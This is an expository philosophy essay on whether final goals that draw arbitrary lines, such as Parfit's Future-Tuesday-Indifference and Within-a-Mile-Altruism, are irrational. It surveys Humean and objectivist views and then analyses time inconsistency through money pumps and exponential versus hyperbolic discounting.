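# Arbitrary distinctions in ultimate values, and whether they are grounds for rejecting an agent's goals

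## What does it mean to say that a final goal is arbitrary?

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be mistaken in having such a goal, and they often explore the question by imagining people whose concern for something stops at an odd cutoff.

Suppose a river floods a town on the Greenwich meridian. A rich man in another country pays for food and beds for every family east of the meridian but sends nothing to the families west of it, some of whom live across the street from people he has helped. He does this only because he cares a great deal about suffering east of the line and not at all about suffering west of it. He does not believe that the western families are richer, safer, or to blame for the flood. He knows that the meridian is a mapmakers' convention, and he is not using it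 to limit his spending.

Most people would think badly of him, but philosophers disagree about whether he has also made an error of reason. Some think he has, because he treats two families differently when nothing about them could justify the difference. They see this as a fault in a goal, much as an unexplained exception is a fault in a scientific theory. Their opponents may agree that he is callous, but they deny that a final goal can be correct or incorrect. If they are right, the oddness of the line is not evidence of a mistake.

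### Final goals and means

In *Irrational Desires* (1991), Donald Hubin illustrates the difference between final goals and means with a woman who wants to turn on the tap because she wants a drink of water and believes the tap will supply one. Her desire to turn on the tap is derivative, while her desire for the drink is normally what Hubin calls a basic desire, or final goal. A desire's history does not determine which kind it is. Hubin imagines someone who has so long associated turning taps with the pleasure of a cool drink that turning them, once only a means, is now something she wants for its own sake, and so a final goal.

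Means are easy to criticise because the critic can judge them by the person's own goal. If the water company has shut off the supply, anyone can tell a thirsty woman that turning the tap is pointless without questioning her thirst. A final goal serves no further goal by which the critic could judge it. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume described what happens when someone keeps asking for reasons. A man exercises for the sake of his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. He might have said instead that he needs health to do his job, the job to earn money, and money to buy pleasure, but he could give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume thought that the reasons must end somewhere, since people cannot want each thing only for the sake of another without end.

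The man who cares about suffering only east of a meridian cannot give a further reason for that limit. This alone does not distinguish him from people who hate pain and cannot say why.

### Hume and the objectivists

Hume's argument that reason cannot reject a final goal starts from his claim, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, that reason discovers truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, and the world may not be that way. Hume thought that a passion (his word covers desires as well as emotions) represents nothing. He called it an "original existence", a fact about the person, like being thirsty or sick or "more than five foot high". In his view, anger or longing therefore cannot contradict the facts any more than someone's height can.

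That leaves only two senses in which a passion can be called unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as in Hubin's example of a man who wants to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires. Or the person may choose means that will not bring about the end. In both cases Hume thought the fault lay in the judgment, not the passion, and he expected the passion to stop once the person saw the error. A man who longs for a fruit, for example, stops longing for it when he learns that it tastes bad. Where there is no such error, Hume accepted that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on one's own finger. The man with the meridian makes neither mistake, since the flood is real and the beds are reaching the people he wants to help.

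Hume's argument has a gap because it assumes that reason judges only truth and falsehood. The British philosopher Derek Parfit objected that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, and Hubin, who defends Hume's conclusion, concedes the point. Hubin gives the example of a gambler who cares only about his winnings and knows that each result in a series is independent of the last, but bets in a way that would make sense only if one result affected the next. None of the gambler's beliefs is false, yet he acts irrationally. So something can be contrary to reason without representing the world.

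This refutes Hume's argument but not his position, because the gambler's failure is still a failure to serve his own goal. Defenders of the Humean view now usually hold that final goals cannot be irrational in themselves. On this view, a critic can fault them only for resting on false beliefs, being pursued by poorly chosen means or conflicting with the agent's other goals.

The main rival is objectivism about reasons, the view that our reasons to want things come from facts about those things, not from our desires. In the standard example, the way pain feels gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, including someone who happens not to care. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, compares failing to care about what matters with failing to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, since both are open to rational criticism for similar reasons. Chappell also argues that the opposite view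 is odd, because if desires give reasons simply by being desires, a wish to count blades of grass has the same standing as an equally strong wish to avoid agony.

The two views are hard to tell apart in everyday cases. Parfit (2001) explains in *Rationality and Reasons* that people mostly want things that are worth having, and when they want something else, getting it may still please them and missing it may distress them. An objectivist can count all of this in favour of doing what one wants. Parfit therefore thought the deepest disagreement was over reasons for having desires in the first place.

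The flood example illustrates that disagreement. Both sides can agree that the man has a reason to help the eastern families. A Humean would say he has this reason because he cares about them, and an objectivist would say he has it because they need help. But the western families need help just as badly, so on the objectivist's view he also has a reason to help them, and he is failing to respond to it. A Humean would say he has no reason to help them unless doing so would serve something else he wants.

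The man's knowledge of the facts matters here. Parfit held that reasons come from the facts, while the rationality of a choice depends on what the chooser believes. Someone who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may rationally jump into the canal, though he has no reason to. When an agent knows all the relevant facts, what he has reason to do is also what it is rational for him to do. Philosophers give the agents in their odd cases this knowledge to rule out ignorance.

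Humeans as well as objectivists can criticize a goal as arbitrary. Chappell points out that a sophisticated Humean could require a person's desires to fit together and to avoid arbitrary distinctions, while still allowing that any single desire could be rational when combined with suitable others. The man with the meridian could satisfy that requirement either by extending his help to the west or by abandoning the east. An objectivist would think abandoning the east worse than the original fault, since the man would then be ignoring twice as much of what matters. The complaint that a goal draws an arbitrary line is therefore separate from the complaint that it aims at the wrong things.

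### Three versions of the Present-aim Theory

Parfit's 1984 discussion of odd goals began from a family of theories closer to Hume's. According to the Present-aim Theory, what a person has most reason to do depends on what they want or value when they act. Parfit distinguished three versions of this theory.

- On the **Instrumental Theory**, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires, whatever they are. The man should pay for the eastern beds and keep the rest of his money.
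- On the **Deliberative Theory**, what counts is what he would want after ideal deliberation, that is, if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. If his concern would still stop at the meridian, the advice is the same.
- On the **Critical Theory**, some desires, or some combinations of desires, are irrational even in a well-informed and clear-headed person, and they provide no good reasons for acting. Other desires may be rationally required. A critic could therefore fault the man for where his concern stops, or for lacking a concern for the western families that he ought to have.

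The Critical Theory allows these verdicts, but someone who accepts it still has to argue that this man's pattern of concern (how much he cares about each of several things relative to the others) is irrational.

A defender of the Deliberative Theory might reply that nobody who thought clearly would go on caring in this way. Parfit answered that this is either a definition or a prediction. If "thinking clearly" excludes such concerns by definition, the defender has had to decide which concerns are irrational and so has conceded Parfit's point. If the reply is a prediction about human psychology, it may be false. Even if it is true, the theory is incomplete, because a full account of rationality should include the claim that the concern is irrational, whether or not any clear thinker would have it.

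Chappell, in *Reflecting on Irrational Desires* (2007), was not persuaded that the Deliberative and Critical theories differ. He argued that surviving ideal reflection is what makes a desire rational, and that a theory that lists the bad desires in advance looks more like the Ten Commandments than an account of reasoning. A reader suggested that the theories differ because the Deliberative theorist lets deliberation draw only on factual information, while the Critical theorist also allows claims about value. Chappell replied that this doesn't fit Parfit's text well, since the Deliberative Theory requires clear thinking as well as the facts.

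The suggestion may well be wrong as a reading of Parfit, but it helps with the flood example. The man already has all the facts, so information about meridians or families will not change what he cares about. A critic therefore needs either a claim about what is worth caring about or a rule about how a person's concerns should fit together.

Parfit uses "irrational" broadly, to mean "open to rational criticism", and treats it as a matter of degree. A mildly irrational desire may still give its owner some reason to act, though a weaker one than a desire with no such fault would. In ordinary speech the word suggests something close to madness, which is too strong for most desires open to rational criticism, just as "wicked" is too strong for most wrong acts. Hubin also uses "irrational" for anything open to rational criticism, so he and Parfit are disagreeing about the same thing.

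### Four things "arbitrary" can mean

People who call a goal arbitrary may mean that it has no further reason behind it. In this sense every final goal is arbitrary, including the desire to avoid pain, which is why Hubin thinks the charge cannot single out the strange ones. This sense also excludes some distinctions that look just as odd. For example, a county charity may turn away a family living ten yards outside the county. Because this restriction is a policy and not a final goal, the trustees can give reasons for it, such as their limited money and a promise they made to their donors.

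People who call a final goal arbitrary may instead mean that it depends on a positional property, one that a thing has only because of its place or date, such as being east of the meridian or falling on a Tuesday. Suppose a man cares about hunger only east of the meridian. If a hungry family moves across the street from the west side to the east, he starts to care about them, although their hunger has not changed. Parfit's best-known cases, a man indifferent to his own pain on future Tuesdays and a man who cares greatly only about people within a mile of his home, also have this feature.

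"Arbitrary" often just means idiosyncratic. Hubin discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who wants a saucer of mud for no further purpose. Hardly anyone shares this desire, but it need not depend on place or date, and a few words describe it completely. If she explained that the mud came from her old home and reminded her of it, other people would find her easier to understand. Hubin thinks they would sympathize with her more, but that this would not show she previously lacked a reason to hold the saucer. A goal can also depend on place or date without being rare. Many people, for example, care less about a pain the further off it is in time. And even if everyone shared the rich man's indifference to the west, the meridian would be no better a place to stop caring.

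Finally, a goal may be arbitrary because it needs a long or gerrymandered description, one that groups things with no unifying feature. David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* gives the example of a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis used the example to discuss how to work out what a person believes and wants from what they do, not to accuse anyone of irrationality. Many perverse interpretations fit a person's behaviour as well as the sensible one does, and he argued that an interpreter should presume the plain desire for long life.

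Lewis's example mentions a day of the week, but a gerrymandered goal need not be positional. Someone might care only about people who are left-handed, or red-haired, or allergic to nuts. The rich man's goal is positional, yet it takes only one short sentence to describe. Awkward boundaries can also be common. Many people cannot bear the squeak of chalk but do not mind other squeaks very close to it in pitch and timbre. Describing their dislike in acoustic terms might take a paragraph, but "squeaking chalk" is enough in ordinary English, so the length of a description depends partly on the vocabulary. Lewis avoided relying on vocabulary alone by supposing that properties are natural to different degrees.

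Critics of the man with the meridian accuse him of drawing an arbitrary distinction, which none of these senses quite captures. A distinction is arbitrary in this sense if someone cares differently about two things and no relevant difference between them can be given. A positional or gerrymandered boundary is a good sign of this, but rarity is not. Which differences are relevant can depend on the point of view. Hubin notes that the fact that a pain is mine and not yours may be arbitrary from the point of view of morality but not at all arbitrary from the point of view of prudence.

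### Three things "rejecting" a goal can mean

Suppose the critics are right about the distinction. They might conclude that the man should give up his goal, that other people may call it irrational, or that other people may resist it by withholding help or getting in his way. Each of these conclusions needs different support.

A person can have reason to give up a desire that has nothing wrong with it in itself. Hubin mentions someone whose desire to watch the late show every night keeps her from things that matter more to her. She would be better off without that desire, but it would be harmless in someone who had nothing to do in the mornings.

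It can also be wrong to stand in the way of a desire even when it is fair to call that desire irrational. Parfit discussed a claustrophobic person in an enclosed space who badly wants to get out, though he knows he is in no danger. Parfit was willing to call this desire irrational, but he thought it indirectly gave the person a reason to leave, because it made him intensely dislike being there. Someone outside who agrees that the fear is baseless should still open the door.

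People can resist an agent's goal without calling the agent irrational. Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and external reasons* that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the motive for doing it by sound deliberation from motives he already has. In his example, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If the family admit that nothing Owen cares about could lead him to join, then on Williams's view any suggestion that he is being irrational is "bluff". Williams thought that critics may still sensibly call a man inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent.

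The western families could say the first three things about the rich man, try to shame him into helping, or vote against him if he ran for mayor, all without settling whether Hume was right. A proof that his concern is irrational would bear more directly on what he has reason to do, because in Parfit's account a wholly irrational desire gives its owner no direct reason to act on it. Such a proof would not show that anyone may stop him from feeding the families in the east.

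## Why did Derek Parfit call some patterns of concern irrational?

Someone who accepts the Critical Theory still has to show that a particular desire is irrational. Parfit's attempt, published in 1984, starts from the reasons people give for what they do. A man reading a history book will usually explain this by saying what makes the book worth reading, such as its wit or its account of the causes of the First World War, rather than by saying that he wants to read it. Parfit took this to suggest that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and more irrational to want something worth avoiding. He imagined a person who wants to be in great pain at some later time, knowing that he will not enjoy it, feel less guilty because of it or benefit in any other way.

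Parfit suspected that few real desires are like this. People who feel an urge to jump at the edge of a cliff may want to soar through the air, which is worth wanting. Even lovers who want to die at the height of their ecstasy may be trying to keep it from fading, which Parfit thought unusual but not clearly irrational. His three clearest examples are imaginary cases about how people might compare one pain with another.

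### The three cases

A man with **Future-Tuesday-Indifference** cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. When he plans ahead, he gives no weight to pain on a coming Tuesday. He would book an operation for Tuesday, however painful, to avoid a much milder one on Wednesday. Once Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. In Chappell's telling, he also knows that he will regret the choice, and does not care about that either.

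Parfit ruled out every mistake that might explain the man's indifference. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more. He agrees that the person suffering on Tuesday will be him, just as it would be on any other day. He knows that Tuesday is part of a conventional calendar and that its name comes from a religion he thinks false. He has no other belief that might justify his indifference, which Parfit called a "bare fact" about him.

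Parfit also described a man with a **bias towards the next year**, an example closer to ordinary life, because some readers will think the previous example too bizarre to learn anything from. Most people care more about the near future than the distant future. This man cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months, and half as much about everything after that. He too has no false beliefs about time or about who he will be, and he knows that pains in later years will be just as painful.

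Suppose a man cares half as much about pain that is more than a year away. He must choose between two weeks of pain 11 months from now and three weeks of equally bad pain 13 months from now. The two weeks count as 2 and the three weeks count as 1.5, so he chooses the longer ordeal. If both fell within the year, they would count as 2 and 3, and he would choose the shorter one. Asked why he prefers the extra week of pain, he says that it is more than a year away. Parfit thought a person could perhaps defend caring less about a pain because it is further off, but he could not see how a pain 53 weeks away could deserve only half the concern of one 52 weeks away.

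**Within-a-Mile-Altruism** applies the same idea to other people. A man cares greatly about everyone less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further away. If a fire or flood strikes within the mile, he gives generously to the victims. If it strikes a mile and a quarter away, he does not help. Parfit specified that the man really does care less about suffering beyond the mile, and has not chosen the mile as a way to limit his spending. The man is not mistaken about how badly those people are suffering, and he could measure how far away they live.

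### The argument

Parfit's argument about the Tuesday man can be set out in five steps:

1. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday only because the agony will be on a Tuesday.
2. Being on a Tuesday is a purely positional property, and it is no reason to prefer the agony.
3. So he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. Preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.
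5. So his preference is irrational.

The same steps apply to the man with the bias towards the next year, with "more than a year away" in place of "on a Tuesday". The altruist is not choosing between his own pains, so the complaint against him is that he cares less about one of two equally bad sufferings for no reason.

Parfit stipulated that the man prefers the agony only because of its date, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that the date is no reason for the preference. He could not defend this claim by saying that position never matters, because being further in the future is also a positional property, and he had left open whether it could justify caring less. He said that in his cases the property is positional and also "draws an arbitrary line", but he still needed to establish that the line is arbitrary.

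Parfit supported the claim mostly by asking how it could matter that one suffering stranger is just under a mile away and another just over. This challenge has some force, because if the difference did matter, somebody should be able to explain why, and Parfit built his cases to exclude the usual explanations, such as a difference in how much the pain hurts or in who will feel it. But he relied on a judgment about the cases that he did not derive from anything more basic.

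A follower of Hume such as Hubin can agree that the date is no reason to prefer the worse pain, but deny that preferring it for no reason is irrational. Sharon Street, also sympathetic to Hume, has argued that the Tuesday man could be perfectly coherent.

### What Parfit exempted

Parfit agreed with Hume about one large class of desires, the likes and dislikes involved in physical pleasure and pain. He loved cold showers, knew that other people hate them, and thought neither side was mistaken. He also thought it was not irrational to like a taste that disgusts everyone else. He said the same of people who cannot bear squeaking chalk, although the boundary of that dislike is as odd as any in his three cases.

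Squeaking chalk really is unpleasant to these people, and similar squeaks are not, but the Tuesday man's agony will be just as unpleasant to him as agony on any other day. Suppose he hates squeaking chalk all week, but arranges to hear it for hours next Tuesday to avoid a single squeak on Wednesday. On Parfit's account, his hatred of the sound can't be criticized, but his plan is irrational.

Parfit therefore aimed his criticism at people's preferences about which pains and pleasures to have, and even there he allowed many defences. A person may choose the worse of two pains because he believes he owes a penance, wants to toughen himself against later pains or strengthen his will, or expects suffering to make him wiser. Any of these reasons could make the choice rational, but the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has no such purpose.

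Parfit also did not object to strange or pointless goals as such. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had imagined someone who, for no reason, wants parsley to be on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto the next rocket. Parfit called this "an excellent whim", but thought that wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor one. He did not explain the difference, though many readers will see what he meant.

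More surprisingly, he exempted some patterns of concern for other people. He thought it was not irrational to care equally about everyone, or to care more about members of one's own community, which some people think morality requires. He also said that having no concern for others, though "deplorable", may not be irrational.

### Helping some strangers and helping none

This last exemption fits awkwardly with what Parfit said about the altruist. Suppose a flood destroys houses on both sides of the one-mile boundary. The altruist finds beds for twenty families inside it and does nothing for the families outside. His neighbour, who cares only about himself, helps no one. On Parfit's account the altruist is irrational and the neighbour may not be, even though the altruist does much more for the families inside and no less for those outside.

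Parfit could reply that he was not ranking the two men morally. The altruist can be the better man and still make a mistake that his neighbour does not. Similarly, a teacher who marks every essay but gives two identical ones different grades does more for her class than a colleague who refuses to mark any. Most students would prefer the first teacher, but only she has graded inconsistently.

The best explanation of that mistake is that the altruist's own concern commits him to helping more people than he does. When he helps a family inside the mile, he treats a stranger's suffering as worth relieving. A family just outside is suffering in the same way, so whatever he was responding to in the first family is also there in the second. The neighbour has no such commitment, because he never treats a stranger's suffering as worth relieving. Chappell uses the word "structural" for requirements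 like this one, which concern how a person's desires fit together.

The altruist might answer that he has only ever cared about suffering within a mile of his home, and has always acted on that concern. Parfit would then have to say that being within a mile cannot be part of what makes suffering worth relieving. That is a version of the claim that position gives no reason for concern, so appealing to the altruist's commitments does not remove the need for that claim.

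Parfit deliberately left open whether concern for the needs of others is rationally required. If it is, the neighbour is irrational too, and he falls further short of the requirement than the altruist does.

### Adams's complaint

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), the philosopher Robert Adams agreed with Parfit that final goals can be more or less rational. But he complained that Parfit gives little help in finding plausible and general criteria for judging them.

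Parfit's text suggests one possible rule, that concern should never vary with a purely positional property, such as place or date. But this rule would condemn everyone who cares less about more distant pains, which Parfit was not yet ready to do. It would also miss some equally odd patterns, such as a man caring only about strangers whose surnames have an even number of letters. The length of a surname is not a positional property, but it seems no better a reason than distance for ignoring someone's suffering.

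Adams made a related point about Parfit's attack on the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. According to this theory, it matters whose pain it is but not when the pain will come. Parfit argued that the theory's defenders have no good argument for treating person and time differently. Adams asked why Parfit did not need an argument for giving rational importance to pain but not to other sensations, such as the smell of eucalyptus. Parfit might answer that pain obviously matters and the smell does not, but Adams thought that would return the discussion to intuition.

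Adams thought intuitions had some value. He rejected the Self-interest Theory himself, convinced by Parfit's simplest objection, that wanting to achieve something or to help other people seems no less rational than favouring oneself. His complaint therefore does little to weaken the verdict on the Tuesday man, since most readers share it. It matters more where readers disagree, as they do about caring less for distant pains, because Parfit's examples give the two sides no rule for settling the question.

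### Reasons from the nature of pain

By 2001 Parfit had a fuller account of reasons for desires. He distinguished object-given reasons, which come from facts about the thing a person wants, from state-given reasons, which come from facts about the person's wanting it. Suppose someone knows that he will be tortured tomorrow. He might be better off if he wanted to be tortured, because he could then look forward to it happily. That would be a reason to make himself want it, if he could. But it would not make torture worth wanting, and Parfit thought the desire would still be irrational.

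In 1984 Parfit had stressed that the date gives the Tuesday man no reason to prefer the agony. In this account he added that the greater pain gives the man a strong reason not to prefer it. This helps explain why the man differs from someone who wants parsley on the moon. That person may also have no reason for his whim, but he is not ignoring a strong reason against it.

Parfit could also explain why bodily likes and dislikes are exempt from the charge of irrationality. In his view, disliking a sensation is part of what makes it painful or unpleasant. The dislike cannot be a mistaken response to the unpleasantness, because the sensation would not be unpleasant without the dislike. This partly answers Adams's question about eucalyptus. People in pain dislike what they are feeling, while many people don't mind the smell of eucalyptus. Anyone who hated the smell as much as people hate pain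 would have a similar reason to avoid it.

Adams could still ask why the fact that someone will hate an experience is a reason to avoid it. Parfit did not think the idea of a reason could be explained in other terms. He also admitted that it is hard to say which features of things give people reasons to want them for their own sake. Philosophers who share his general view disagree about whether knowledge or fame, for example, is worth having for itself. So Parfit had said more about where reasons come from, but still had no general test for finding them.

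Parfit argued that the Tuesday man's preference is irrational even though all his beliefs are true and rational, whereas many writers hold that a desire is rational if it depends on true or rational beliefs. On Parfit's account, the preference would be rational only if it rested on some irrational belief, such as that agony on Tuesdays is somehow unreal. The belief would then be at fault, but the man would be choosing sensibly given what he thought. A belief that future Tuesdays do not matter would not make his preference rational in the same way, because it is a belief about what he has reason to care about. Parfit held that a preference based on such a belief is rational only if the belief is.

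Parfit took a similar view of how preferences arise. He thought the man's indifference to future Tuesdays would not show that he was irrational if a hypnotist had caused it, but would if he had come to it through calm reflection on the facts. So Parfit rejected the Deliberative Theory's test.

In the 2001 paper, Parfit also took a firmer position on caring less about distant pains. He imagined someone who chooses an hour of agony tomorrow over an hour of mild pain starting now. He allowed that the delay might be some reason to care less about the agony. But a day's delay is a very small advantage compared with the difference between agony and mild pain, so he judged this preference irrational too, though less so than the Tuesday man's. He reached this judgment by weighing reasons and did not need to find an arbitrary line.

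### The Agony Argument

Parfit thought that no theory on which all reasons come from desires could explain what is wrong with the Tuesday man. On such a theory, a reason to want to avoid pain for its own sake would have to come from a desire. It could not come from the desire to avoid pain, because a desire cannot be a reason for having that same desire. So if the man does not care about next Tuesday's pain, then on this theory what the pain will be like gives him no reason to start caring.

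A defender of these theories might point out that on Tuesday the man will desperately want the agony to stop. Parfit replied that the theories base reasons on what a person wants now, or would want now after deliberating. He described a smoker who does not care about her later years and still would not if she thought carefully about the facts. If she gets lung cancer, the illness will frustrate many of the desires she has then. In Parfit's view, people who say this gives her a reason to stop smoking now have given up these theories, because they are saying that she has reason to care about her future whether or not she does.

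Chappell reports that in *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit generalized the claim, holding that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, and to try to avoid it. The Agony Argument against the Humean view rests on this claim. If reasons depend on present desires, a person who does not care about future agony has no reason to want to avoid it and may have no reason to take steps against it. Parfit thought people plainly do have such reasons, so he rejected the view.

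Chappell considers a principle that a Humean might add in response, that if a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. The man's desire on Tuesday for the pain to stop would then give him a reason on Monday to choose the Wednesday operation. Chappell doubts that every Humean could accept this principle, because it gives authority to desires the man does not yet have. Even if the principle works, it gives him only a reason to act, and Parfit thought he also had a reason to want to avoid the agony.

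The Agony Argument would also count against a man who was indifferent to his future agony on every day of the week, even though he would draw no arbitrary line. Chappell says that the Tuesday man would only compound his error by becoming consistent in this way. On this view, the man's main fault is that he ignores agony, and his arbitrary rule limits that fault to Tuesdays.

By the same reasoning, if the suffering of strangers gives both the altruist and his neighbour reasons to care, the neighbour ignores more of those reasons and seems more open to rational criticism. Parfit's 2001 account allows that a person's reasons can depend on his relation to other people, so both men may have stronger reasons to care about those they love than about strangers. But that would not explain why a family just inside the mile should matter more than a family just outside it. An objectivist can say that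 the altruist is wrong to ignore the second family. He needs a separate argument, that reason requires people to treat like cases alike, to say that the altruist makes a further mistake by treating the two families differently.

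## Are agents with arbitrary goals inconsistent?

A follower of Hume who calls no final goal irrational in itself can still criticize people whose preferences conflict. Parfit's Tuesday man seems open to that criticism, because he is indifferent to pain on a future Tuesday but stops being indifferent when that Tuesday begins. Perhaps readers find him irrational because of this change of mind, and would react the same way to one that involved no arbitrary distinction. In that case, the example would be poor evidence that arbitrary distinctions are irrational.

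### What the change of mind costs him

Suppose the man would pay £100 to avoid one unit of any pain he cares about. He is due to have an operation on Wednesday that will cause him one unit of pain. On Monday the clinic offers to move it to Tuesday for £60, but warns him that the operation would then cause ten units of pain because the anaesthetist is away that day. On Monday he gives Tuesday's pain no weight. Moving the operation therefore removes all the pain he cares about, which is worth £100 to him, so he pays the £60.

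On Tuesday morning he would give £1,000 to avoid the ten units of pain he now faces, but only £100 to avoid the one unit on Wednesday. He would therefore pay up to £900 to change back, and the clinic charges him £500. He has the operation on Wednesday, as he first arranged, and is £560 poorer. If he needs the same treatment every week, the clinic can take £560 from him each time.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. The man thought each trade was worth making at the time, but together they got him nothing for the money he paid. A Humean can criticise him for this without judging his attitude to Tuesdays, because the man himself would rather have kept the money.

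However, a man who knew his own habits could avoid the trap. On Monday he would foresee paying to change back and refuse the first trade. Or he could ask the clinic for a Tuesday appointment that he cannot cancel. At £60, this leaves him £40 better off by his preferences on Monday, and he spends Tuesday in agony. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes the same choice for people deciding how much to spend and save. A plan that looks best to them now will not look best later, so they can count on following it only if they commit their later selves to it. Otherwise, the best they can do is guess what their later selves will do and plan around that.

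Foresight therefore keeps the man from wasting money, but if he uses it to bind himself, he ends up with ten times the pain. Few readers would think that binding himself made him more reasonable, so the wasted money is probably not what bothers them most.

It is also debatable whether a conflict between Monday's preferences and Tuesday's is a fault in one agent. *Prudence and Perdurance* defends the view that reasons for action belong to "agent-stages", short-lived parts of a person that last just long enough to deliberate and act. On that view, the Monday and Tuesday stages can disagree without either contradicting itself, much as two patients might disagree over who gets the better appointment. The charge of inconsistency assumes that one man is answerable for both preferences, as most people think.

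### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

People can also change their minds in predictable ways without treating any particular day as special. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, many of them prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

Economists explain such choices with a discount function, which gives each reward a weight that depends on how long a person must wait for it. The value of a plan is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by its weight. Two functions are especially common:

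- **Exponential discounting** gives a reward *n* days away the weight γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra day of waiting reduces the weight by the same proportion.
- **Hyperbolic discounting** gives it the weight 1/(1 + κ*n*), where κ is a positive number. The first day of waiting reduces the weight by a larger proportion than the thirtieth.

The table applies both functions to the two sums of money, with γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.2.

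| Discounting | Day of valuation | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Day 0 | 21.46 | 22.43 | $110 |
| Exponential | Day 30 | 100.00 | 104.50 | $110 |
| Hyperbolic | Day 0 | 14.29 | 15.28 | $110 |
| Hyperbolic | Day 30 | 100.00 | 91.67 | $100 |

Between day 0 and day 30, both exponential values grow by the same factor, about 4.66. Values also grow by a common factor for any other rewards and dates. If a reward *r* will arrive on day *t*, its value on day *s* is *r*γᵗ⁻ˢ. Moving the valuation forward by *m* days multiplies this by 1/γᵐ, which is positive and does not depend on *t*. Multiplying every option's value by the same positive number cannot change the options' order, so an exponential discounter's rankings never change merely because time has passed. A more impatient person, with γ = 0.9, prefers the $100 on day 0 and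 still prefers it on day 30.

The hyperbolic value of the $100 grows sevenfold, while that of the $110 grows only sixfold, which is enough to reverse their order.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which hyperbolic discounting leads someone to abandon her own plan. Joining a gym has a utility of −1, exercising at the next step has a utility of −16, and the benefit at the step after that has a utility of 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is immediate and has a weight of 1, and the benefit has a weight of 1/2. Continuing is now worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home, having lost 1 by joining and gained no benefit.

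An exponential discounter would not do this. She values the whole plan at −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ), where the part in brackets is the value of continuing once she has joined. The plan is worth starting only if that part is positive, in which case it is also worth finishing.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that, if weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals. Tomorrow, a person with such weights will compare that day with the next exactly as she now compares today with tomorrow. For her ranking of tomorrow's rewards against the next day's to stay the same overnight, a second day of waiting must reduce the weight by the same proportion as the first. The same goes for every later day.

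### Attaching weights to dates

Strotz's result applies only when weights depend on delay, so it is not a reason to reject special treatment for Tuesdays. Lattimore and Hutter proved a more general result that also covers weights that depend on the date. They allowed an agent to have a new list of weights each time it reconsiders its plans. They showed that its plans never change if and only if each later list is the original list multiplied by a constant, ignoring dates that have already passed.

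Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant doesn't change the rankings, as in exponential discounting. Lattimore and Hutter proved the converse by considering a choice between rewards on two different dates, with the amounts chosen so that the agent is exactly indifferent. If its plans never change, it must still be indifferent when it reconsiders, so the ratio of the two weights must stay the same. Since this is true of any two dates, all the weights can change only by the same factor.

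The theorem doesn't limit how strange the original list can be. An agent could give half weight to every date with a seven in it and never change its plans, as long as it kept giving those dates half weight.

Lattimore and Hutter contrast two agents that both ignore part of the future. One is consistent: it cares equally about everything up to a fixed date and about nothing after it. The other cares only about the present step and the next one, so its cutoff keeps moving. In their example, the second agent can collect a reward that grows the longer it waits. It plans to wait one step and then collect, but at the next step it makes the same plan again, so it waits forever and receives nothing.

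Parfit's man who is biased towards the next year also has a moving cutoff. He chooses the longer of two ordeals because it is more than a year away, but two months later both are less than a year away, and he wishes he had chosen the shorter one.

The Tuesday man also fails the test. On Monday his weights for Tuesday and Wednesday are 0 and 1, and on Tuesday they are 1 and 1. Multiplying 0 by a constant cannot give 1. So in two of Parfit's three cases, the man makes an arbitrary distinction and also predictably changes his mind. Readers who call these men irrational may be reacting to the distinction or to the change of mind.

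We can separate the two by imagining a man who gives no weight to pain on any Tuesday, even on Tuesday itself. On Monday he pays the clinic £60 to bring his operation forward, as Parfit's man did. On Tuesday the clinic offers to move it back, and he refuses, even if the change is free. He has the operation, suffers ten units of pain, and is still glad on Wednesday that he chose it. The clinic can't charge him for changing his mind, because he never does.

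This man also passes the other usual test of consistency, because his preferences cannot form a cycle. He prefers whichever option contains less total pain on days other than Tuesday, so if he prefers the first option to the second and the second to the third, he must also prefer the first to the third.

An arbitrary line in space can also be drawn around a fixed place instead of around the agent. If Parfit's altruist moves house, he may stop caring about one village and start caring about another. Someone who cares only about people born near the Leaning Tower of Pisa can move anywhere without changing whom he cares about.

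### Is it inconsistent to treat dates differently?

A critic might still think the steady man is inconsistent, because he gives different answers to questions that look the same. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) helps explain this by distinguishing time consistency from two similar conditions. Preferences are stationary if delaying both options by the same amount never changes which one a person prefers. They are time-invariant if a person who faces the same options after the same delays makes the same choice whatever the date. Any two of these three conditions imply the third, but preferences can be time-consistent without meeting either of the others.

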